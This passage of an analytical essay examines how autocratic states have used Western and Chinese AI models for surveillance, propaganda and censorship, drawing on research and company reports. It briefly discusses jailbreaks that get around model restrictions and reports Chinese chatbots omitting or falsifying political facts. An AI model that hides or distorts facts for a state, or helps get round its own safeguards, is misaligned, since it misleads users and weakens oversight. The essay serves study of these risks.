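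The arguments differ most in their remedies. Drexel and Withers wanted companies to publish less about their leading models. The Strategist urges democratic governments to favour "open and inspectable AI systems", to refuse to buy models with hidden political filters, and to protect the researchers and journalists who test for them. "Open" does not necessarily mean downloadable weights here, but it suggests more disclosure. People can therefore agree that the release debate neglected citizens of autocracies and still disagree about whether those citizens need more openness or less.

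Drexel and Withers call for export restrictions on the most advanced generative models, while the ASPI researchers call for restrictions on surveillance and opinion-shaping technologies. A general-purpose language model can both summarise an informer's reports and write editorials, so officials applying the ASPI rule would have to decide whether it covers such models.

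## What autocratic states have done with Western models

Drexel and Withers assumed that what Western companies release will reach the ministries, police forces and armies of autocracies, and some of it has. A state body can download a model's weights, use a hosted service, buy a model or steal one. Most of the documented cases are downloads and hosted accounts in China. Many of these cases are research papers or proposals, so they are better evidence of intent than of actual use.

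### Downloaded weights

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described a system called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on military conversations to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using the system.

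Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, used to train a large model. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the part of the training that requires trillions of tokens.

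It is unclear which version of Llama the researchers used for ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) calls the model only "Llama 13B". Almost anyone who accepted Llama 2's licence could download it for free. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, they may have got the weights from the 2023 leak, in which case a norm against open release would not have stopped them.

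Haver also points out that the ChatBIT paper warned that current language models hallucinate too much to be used directly for intelligence work, which suggests that ChatBIT was not a finished weapon.

Pomfret and Pang found two more papers of this kind. In one, researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. The other, from June 2024, described using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. The policing paper comes closest to what worried Drexel and Withers, but Pomfret and Pang do not report that any police force adopted the method.

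Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Its licence prohibited military uses and espionage, but the company had few ways to enforce these bans against people who already had the model file. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that analysed the papers, called for stronger oversight. In the same month as the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama for purposes the licence had prohibited. RSIS (2025), an international affairs school in Singapore, cites this change as a case of Western principles giving way.

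OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that promoted the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales texts, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other networks, look for calls for demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to belong to the tool. The model most often specified in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer.

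According to the texts, results had also already gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not confirm this or tell whether anyone had run the code. It banned the accounts the developers had used for proofreading, but they still had their copy of Llama.

In Russia, the evidence of actual use is stronger. Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b that CopyCop, a Russian influence network that impersonates news outlets, was probably using to write articles. According to the company's summary, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the network hosts these models itself. No American provider can therefore close its account, and the models' refusals have been removed. CopyCop was publishing, so the system was in operation. But its targets included Moldova, Armenia,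 France and the United States, and we can learn little from the case about what Russians read at home.

### Accounts on hosted services

OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so users there connect through virtual private networks, which hide their location. The company looks for misuse and publishes some of the cases it finds. The table covers the "Peer Review" accounts and five later cases, taken from OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts in every case.

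| Reported | Likely user | What they wanted from ChatGPT | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | People promoting a surveillance tool | Sales texts and repairs to code | No evidence of where, or whether, the tool ran |
| October 2025 | Someone claiming a government client | Publicity and project plans for a "probe" to scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content | No confirmed use |
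| October 2025 | Someone probably connected to a government body | A proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give warning of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs | No confirmed use |
| February 2026 | Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement | A plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and editing of status reports | ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the operation apparently went ahead |
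| June 2026 | Staff of a private company working for provincial governments | Comments and images about American data centres, and insults against a dissident | The comments and images appeared on X; ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks |
| June 2026 | People using the vocabulary of China's public security system | Political cartoons, and a concept for monitoring "key persons" online | The cartoons appeared on X; ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it |

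These users mostly asked ChatGPT for help with office work, such as proposals, publicity and reports. OpenAI did not see them use its models to conduct surveillance. In October 2025 it judged that the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT on their own rather than an institution adopting it. The Uyghur travel proposal is alarming as evidence of what someone in government wanted, but a competent official could have written it without a language model.

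The user linked to law enforcement revealed the most, because the status reports described a whole programme of "cyber special operations". One report described 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, compared with tens of thousands on foreign ones. These figures come from one person, and OpenAI could not check most of them, but they fit Drexel and Withers's premise that autocracies direct far more propaganda at their own people than at foreigners.

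The work went beyond posting. In one report, the police had arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet. Another described how officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord. According to the user, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images and is made by the Western company Ultralytics. If that is accurate, the only Western tool listed was not a generative model.

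The refusal is the closest thing in these reports to an experiment. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and it declined. At the end of the month, the same user returned with a report on the campaign's progress, and OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online that its models had apparently not produced. The refusal therefore delayed the operators by two weeks at most. The campaign went badly, and none of its YouTube videos got more than four views, but it is unclear whether better tools would have changed anyone's mind.

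Chinese military researchers have made more lasting use of hosted models by training their own models on the outputs. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them about this technique, known as distillation. One 2025 paper came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Researchers there considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks.

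Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts text for social media monitoring and content moderation. The program could be used for censorship within China. Anthropic replied that it does not sell access to Claude in China and watches for violations. Closing an account achieves little once the researchers have the examples.

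Several of the papers that Reuters describes are about shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone or other military hardware, and Reuters does not name an American model as the source. The number 80 is therefore not a count of military systems derived from ChatGPT or Claude.

OpenAI's reports also describe users linked to other autocracies. In the three months to June 2025, the company disrupted ten operations, four of which probably originated in China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the others included covert influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's October report of the same title describes a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies'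 video generators.

The largest Russian case involved Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate and write posts for Rybar's own channels, and to produce batches of comments that accounts with no visible connection to Rybar then posted as if from different parts of the world. In February 2026 OpenAI placed the operation at the top of level three on a six-level impact scale, because it had spread widely without mainstream news outlets picking it up. OpenAI also noticed that posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending mostly on how popular the posting account was.

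### Purchase, partnership and theft

A Chinese police bureau can't simply sign a contract with Anthropic, so it usually buys a finished product from a Chinese contractor, which picks the model. If its sales texts were accurate, the Qianyue tool would have given the security services access to Llama this way. Haver found that the Chinese army has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that one contractor claims to have supplied the army with a model based on DeepSeek. Gulf governments, by contrast, openly make commercial deals with American AI companies.

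Partnership is mostly scientific collaboration. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Pomfret and Pang that Chinese and American researchers work together too closely for anyone to shut China out of new developments. This collaboration spreads methods more than finished models, and release norms for weights hardly affect it.

Theft is the hardest route to assess, because a state agency that had stolen a model would have no reason to publish research about it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train its models while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files could help someone build a training centre, but they were not model weights. Commey's fast adversary, who can steal a withheld system, may well exist, but none of the cases described here involves a state agency running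 weights it had stolen.

### What Chinese police, courts and censors use

The evidence so far comes from starting with Western models and looking for state users. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the study that The Strategist's article drew on, instead examines how the Chinese state uses AI, based on procurement documents, company filings, official announcements and job advertisements. The language models it names in policing, prosecution and prisons are Chinese.

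Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city and that the police have also used. The same month, the public security bureau of Weiyuan County in Gansu described a platform with DeepSeek that could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues think that the use of generative AI in these systems is still at an early stage. Much of what makes the systems powerful, including face recognition, came before generative AI.

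Shanghai's courts and prosecutors have gone further. In 2019 the city launched the 206 System, built by the Chinese company iFlyTek. The system combines case data from police, prosecutors and courts, and helps officials decide whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that its assessments used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and added DeepSeek in March 2025.

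If the Shanghai case-handling model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a superior. The same applies if the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case. In both published examples, leniency takes more work, in a country where courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024. Defendants in Shanghai learn what the 206 System recommended but not how it reached that recommendation.

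By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts, were using iFlyTek's own language model, Spark. In Anhui province, an iFlyTek system reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing certain cases by 50% to 70%. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports, and to predict their behavior.

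Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell AI censorship tools to smaller domestic companies, which are legally required to police their users. The tools can delete banned material within seconds. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements, which suggest that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements.

Much of this information comes from police bureaus, state media and vendors, which all have an interest in appearing modern, so it is more reliable evidence of adoption than of results. Their claim that the models are Chinese is easier to believe because of a national standard issued in 2025. It requires providers of generative AI services to check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96% must pass. A company that builds on Llama can't inspect Meta's training data, so a Chinese model is the safer choice, at least for a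 public service.

### How Chinese the Chinese models were

Chinese developers have relied heavily on Western releases for some of their models. Early in 2023 Chinese researchers took the weights of Meta's first LLaMA, added Chinese vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text. That November the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which used Llama's architecture (the plan of how a model's parts fit together) but weights that 01.AI had trained itself. DeepSeek also trained its own weights for its first general language model, which largely followed Llama's design.

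Developers of the models described as "built on Llama" benefited from Meta's work in different ways. The makers of ChatBIT started from Meta's weights, which saved most of the cost of training. Copying the architecture instead reduces the number of experiments a developer has to run. Meta had described its architecture in papers, so withholding the weights would not have kept it secret. Drexel and Withers wanted companies to stop publishing technical details as well, which was more consistent than objecting only to open weights.

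Haver judges it very likely that the Chinese armed forces and defence industry also used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience to make military intelligence tools. BigScience made BLOOM, one of the two releases that Drexel and Withers had called a boon to propagandists.

Some models released under Chinese names are built on Western ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller versions, some made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and others by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen. A county police bureau that says it has installed DeepSeek may not have the computers to run the full model, so unless it names the version, outsiders can't rule out that it is using a fine-tuned Llama.

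### What the releases added

The marginal risk test measures how much worse off these users would have been without the Western model. In an invented example, a police tool built on Llama correctly sorts 90% of posts, and the same tool built on Qwen sorts 88%. Llama does all the sorting in the first tool, but its release has added only two percentage points of accuracy. To find the real figure, someone would have to test both models on the police's own task, probably without the police's help.

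Judging roughly by timing, the Western releases probably helped Chinese state bodies most in 2023 and 2024, before the domestic substitutes were good. When Drexel and Withers wrote in February 2023, Chinese developers had little to offer in place of the best Western models. By June 2024, when the ChatBIT paper appeared, a Chinese army researcher could download models from Alibaba or Zhipu AI, so Llama probably added some quality or convenience. Haver thinks it very likely that the army rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found the same move to domestic models in military procurement documents. Reuters, in *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (published by NDTV), counted a dozen army tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

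This doesn't explain why some people working for the Chinese state still went to the trouble of accessing ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose it. The users described in its June 2026 report mostly wanted English comments and images for American readers, and ChatGPT may have been better at producing these, or more familiar to them. An official writing propaganda in Chinese for Chinese readers has less reason to use it.

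The sources also cover some models better than others. OpenAI can see requests to its own models, though it calls its cases a limited snapshot, while Meta can't see what anyone does with downloaded Llama weights. Llama's apparent role in the Qianyue tool came to light only because someone asked ChatGPT to fix the code. There may be many more Llama-based tools whose developers didn't use ChatGPT, or there may be few because Qwen meets developers' needs. Chinese documents are often little help, since they mention a "large model" without specifying which one or even whether it is generative.

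Substitutes for Western models are generally available, but there may not be adequate ones for Uyghur and Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle China's minority languages too poorly for effective monitoring, because companies have little reason to serve such small markets. The Chinese government is paying to develop models that can follow text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and its stated aim is to monitor and control what people say in those languages. A Western open-weight model that was good at Uyghur could save the police some of that work, even if it was no better than DeepSeek at anything else.

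## Whether generative AI strengthens propaganda and censorship at home

Generative AI could strengthen a government's hold over its own people in three ways. It could make propaganda more plentiful or more convincing, so that more citizens believe it. It could make censorship more accurate, removing more of what the government objects to while leaving harmless posts alone. It could also help the police find opponents or emerging protests early enough to act. A propaganda office or police bureau that adopts a language model may still get little out of it, and each mechanism needs its own evidence, because a model that writes unconvincing editorials may be very good at picking out posts to delete.

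### AI-written propaganda in experiments

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real propaganda with articles written by GPT-3. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, asking, for example, whether most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

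Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original articles and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not argue the main claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the figure for the originals. Improving the instructions and keeping only the best article on each topic raised agreement to 52.7%. With an editor's help, GPT-3 could already write propaganda about as well as a human propagandist. But the human-written articles also persuaded readers, so GPT-3 added less influence than the rise from 24.4% suggests.

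A real campaign made the same switch in 2023. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. It copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant. Some of its instructions to the model were left in the published articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. The site then published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch, and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey of 880 American adults, the rewritten articles about the war in Ukraine were slightly less persuasive than the copied ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

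Wack and colleagues concede that something else at DC Weekly may have changed in the same month. Even so, the case supports half of Drexel and Withers's first premise, that AI makes propaganda cheaper, but not the other half, that AI makes it better.

Most of the evidence that generative AI makes propaganda better comes from studies of people's conversations with models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

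Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Two other methods added more. One was telling the model to pack its replies with facts. In the other, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This second method raised the effect of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

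Withholding the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive ones from a propaganda ministry. However, the second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service. OpenAI could refuse a ministry that service, though an open model might work instead.

The most persuasive combinations of methods also produced more inaccurate claims (nearly 30%, compared with 16% on average), which would trouble a propagandist less than an honest campaigner.

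Studies comparing AI with human persuaders have had mixed results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which included an experiment with 5,267 people, found no consistent advantage for chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with experts, including world champion debaters, and found AI more persuasive. If the newer result holds, AI could let a government use expert-level persuasion on every citizen, which it could not do by hiring more staff.

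### Getting people to have the conversation

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a chosen political topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth chatbot would shift the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

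The covert chatbot was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers steered all users towards economic topics, 40% of users of the persuasive version never saw basic income mentioned. A chatbot that forces the subject on people may drive them to a competitor.

An autocracy can change both conditions. If it decides which chatbots people may use, those who notice the slant have fewer alternatives. It could also require students or officials to hold openly persuasive conversations as part of their political education, although they may resist a conversation they are forced to have. The result is therefore more reassuring about a company in a competitive market than about a state that can restrict people's choices.

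### Readers who distrust the source

All these experiments took place in the United States or Britain, and there seems to be no comparable study of people living in autocracies. The results may not apply to them, because many already discount what official media say.

Suppose state television reports a good harvest 95% of the time when the harvest is good and 90% of the time when it is bad. A viewer who initially thought good and bad harvests equally likely should put the chance of a good one at only 51% after seeing the report. Better writing would hardly make the report more convincing, because the viewer is judging the source. By contrast, the Americans who read GPT-3's articles learned from the researchers only afterwards that the material came from propaganda sources.

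A government can hide the source of its propaganda by posing as ordinary citizens, and a language model makes it easier to maintain thousands of false identities. That might bring the effect closer to the American results. But once people expect machines to run many accounts, they may discount strangers' posts as well.

The closest evidence from an autocracy concerns propaganda without AI. In *The effects of government propaganda in electoral authoritarian regimes*, Lutscher, Dræge and Knutsen (2026) ran two experiments in Turkey, which they class as authoritarian although it holds elections. Government propaganda made supporters more loyal and readier to mobilise. It made opponents angrier but less willing to protest, though some of the effect weakened during intense political periods such as the 2023 election campaign.

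Propaganda can therefore help a government without changing its opponents' minds, perhaps by reminding them how powerful the state is. If so, surveys that measure agreement miss part of the effect, and the extra propaganda AI produces could matter even if nobody believes it. But producing a lot of propaganda may no longer make a state look powerful once everyone knows how little it costs.

### From keyword lists to language models

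The simplest automated censor is a list of forbidden words. A list that includes "Tiananmen" blocks a tourist's post about visiting the square, but misses "May 35th", which Chinese internet users have written in place of 4 June, the date of the 1989 massacre. Older machine-learning systems can consider more of the context, but people have to label many examples before the system can recognise a new subject.

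A censor can give a language model a written instruction, such as to remove posts that blame the city government for a flood but leave requests for help. The model can apply the rule within minutes, and it has some chance of recognising sarcastic praise for the mayor. Running a large model on every post would be expensive, so a platform would probably use a word list for the easy cases and send only the doubtful ones to the model.

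Law (2026, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*) writes that powerful AI systems now enable censorship in China, and Ryan and colleagues found companies selling such systems. But outsiders don't seem to have measured how many more forbidden posts a language model catches than an older system, or how many fewer harmless posts it removes. The claim that language models make the censorship of posts more precise therefore rests mainly on what they can do with other kinds of text.

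### What Chinese chatbots leave out

Researchers know more about the censorship of chatbots' own answers. China's August 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

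The difference could come from Chinese training data or customers' preferences rather than government rules. However, the models' country of origin affected refusals much more than the language of the question did, and the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins may also explain that. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals, but the whole pattern is hard to explain without it.

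Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright in the paper's tests, but its answers left out material that had appeared in its written reasoning, particularly on governance, civic rights and public mobilisation. Someone who gets a fluent answer with the main facts missing has no warning that the subject is sensitive, as they would with a refusal.

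Some of this censorship is in the model's weights, and some is applied by the service that runs the model. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that DeepSeek began an answer and then replaced it with a standard message, which suggests a separate filter. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early test for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Yu compared Chinese models on Hugging Face with the versions offered on Chinese platforms. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qianwen defended the right to mock national leaders. On the Chinese platform, it answered that this depended on the type of government. DeepSeek followed the official line in both places, so its developer had probably trained that line into the model.

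Models from outside China also have political slants. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They found that models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West differed in how favourably they described these figures. American models also differed from one another, so a slant alone doesn't show that a government imposed it.

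### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

The methods that produce these refusals came largely from efforts to make AI safe. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers, who try to make AI behave as people intend, are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. Their main premise is that the methods work whatever the developer's intentions. A company can use the same procedure to train a model to refuse questions about making bombs or about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

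| Method | Use for safety | Use for censorship | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Leave out dangerous or adult material | Leave out banned events and opinions | Training the model from scratch, with the deepest effect |
| Training the model on preferred answers | Refuse to help build a bomb | Refuse to criticise the ruling party | The weights and a fair amount of computing power; more training can undo it |
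| Adding instructions and filters while the model runs | Stop an answer that contains malware | Replace an answer that criticises a leader | Control of the service; quick to change, but shallow |

Moonshot used the first method when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Ball and Hackemann illustrate the second with a report that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

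The argument shows that censors can use these methods and that some do, but it is less clear how much new alignment research adds to their power. A government can already ban foreign models and block words, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and Chinese companies needed some way to control their chatbots before they could sell them. Without good methods, the government might have kept chatbots from the public altogether, so alignment may have given Chinese citizens a useful assistant that avoids politics instead of none.

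The conflict is sharper over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Some people think they protect free speech, much as VPNs do by getting around internet blocks. A fix that stops criminals from getting malware would also stop students from reading about Liu Xiaobo if censors adopted it.

Ball and Hackemann propose outside audits, competition between models and public education rather than an end to alignment research. They admit that nobody has worked out what to do when the state is the malicious actor. Norms about releasing model weights wouldn't help much either, since researchers publish the methods in papers.

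### Face recognition and protest

The strongest statistical evidence on detecting dissent concerns face recognition, an older, non-generative kind of AI that matches camera images to identities. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts.

Police and other security agencies bought more face recognition software in the quarter after local unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest preceded an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Going by the study's summary figures, this means that about 18 more incidents in a prefecture were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and those that had bought more of the software later hired fewer police.

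It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because the places that buy most are the ones that expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more facial recognition for public security. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* notes that the researchers could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest.

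This is good evidence that local governments turn to AI when they feel threatened, and reasonable evidence that face recognition helps them. It includes no estimate for language models. The purchasing data end in 2019, and some of the benefit may have come from the cameras rather than the face recognition.

### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, argues that repression degrades the data used to train censorship AI. People who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves, so the data contains few examples of what they would otherwise write. In a crisis they start to write these opinions, and the AI fails to recognise them when the government needs it most. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

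According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo, using a Chinese social media company's model for rating political sensitivity. In a later abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during crises. More censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

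The Twitter result suggests that the dilemma may not apply to language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, which can include uncensored Chinese writing from abroad, so a censor who uses one may start with the data that Yang's system lacked. A Western open-weight model could help a censor in this way even if it weren't especially good at producing propaganda. Chinese companies can collect foreign text too, but their public chatbots have to meet strict rules on training data. Nobody seems to have tested whether the dilemma applies to language models.

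New forms of protest would remain difficult for censors to detect automatically. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to find. A language model might infer the symbol's meaning from surrounding posts, but only after enough people had used it to make its meaning clear.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that detection systems also miss some real targets and flag some innocent people. Suppose the police monitor 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are planning a protest. A system that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If the police raise the threshold for an alert to reduce the false ones, they miss more of the planners. An autocracy may care less than a democracy about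 arresting innocent people, but its officers still have limited time, and each wrongful arrest may create a new opponent.

An AI system that works poorly can still frighten people. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* summarises research arguing that much of AI's power over citizens lies in their belief that it sees everything. The opposition also suffers when people hide their opinions. *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that under heavy repression neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is. Someone who would join a large protest may stay at home because nobody else seems angry.

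### What would decide between them

Beraja's and Yang's findings are compatible. Cameras record who attended a protest, however careful those people were online, while a censorship model has only what people chose to write. AI could be good at identifying protesters afterwards but bad at predicting who will protest. Yang's argument is more relevant when police use a language model to read posts than when they use it to search travel and camera records.

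Researchers could usefully test an older censorship system and a language model on the same posts from before and during a crisis, then compare how much accuracy each loses. They could repeat the test with a language model trained only on censored text. If the ordinary language model stayed accurate and the one trained on censored text did not, uncensored data would be the likely reason, and it would matter more who releases models trained on such data. Researchers abroad could attempt this with archived copies of posts that censors later deleted.

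Such a test would measure accuracy, but governments care about unrest. To measure unrest, researchers could repeat the weather study in places that adopted language models at different times. They would need to know which agencies had adopted one and when, and have independent records of protests. Beraja and colleagues could use news reports because, they argue, censors had mostly left reports of local unrest alone. If language models make it easy to delete those reports too, protests will seem to decline even where just as many people are protesting.

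## How releases can help citizens of autocracies

Citizens, as well as states, can use a released model for political purposes. They can ask it what happened in Beijing in June 1989, or whether the local government broke the law when it demolished a street. Several governments have tried to stop their citizens from asking, or to make sure they get an approved answer.

### Why autocrats fear chatbots

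*An Ambivalent Alliance*, Beyer's brief for Democracy Reporting International, reports that by 2023 the governments of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had found ways to block tools such as ChatGPT. Censors could already block foreign newspapers' websites. A foreign chatbot can summarise what many such sites report and answer follow-up questions, in a conversation that the local police may be unable to read.

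Domestic models can also embarrass an autocratic government, even when their developers have no wish to criticise it. In April 2023 the Russian lawmaker Sergey Mironov complained that Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, made Russia look bad. He had asked for pictures with the letter Z, a symbol of the war against Ukraine, and got dystopian scenes. Users then noticed that the request "Z Patriot" kept returning the same images of exaggeratedly masculine men. Beyer infers that the developers had given in to pressure and fixed the output in advance.

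In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, gave a reason for autocrats to worry less. She compared today's chatbots to television before cable, when a few channels reached everyone and governments could easily co-opt them. If China blocks foreign chatbots, most people will use DeepSeek or another domestic one, and the government will have to control only a few companies.

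### China's approval rules

China controls those companies mainly through the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Any company that needs a security assessment must also file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it.

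After launch, the provider must also stop any illegal content the chatbot produces, correct the model and report the matter. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must act against the user, keep the records and report that too. The rules prohibit content inciting subversion or "harming the nation's image", so a citizen who asks an approved chatbot for help with a protest leaflet takes a risk. The internet regulator can also have other agencies block foreign services that don't comply.

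By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Another 481 applications had completed a separate registration with local offices, for products that connect to a model someone else has already filed.

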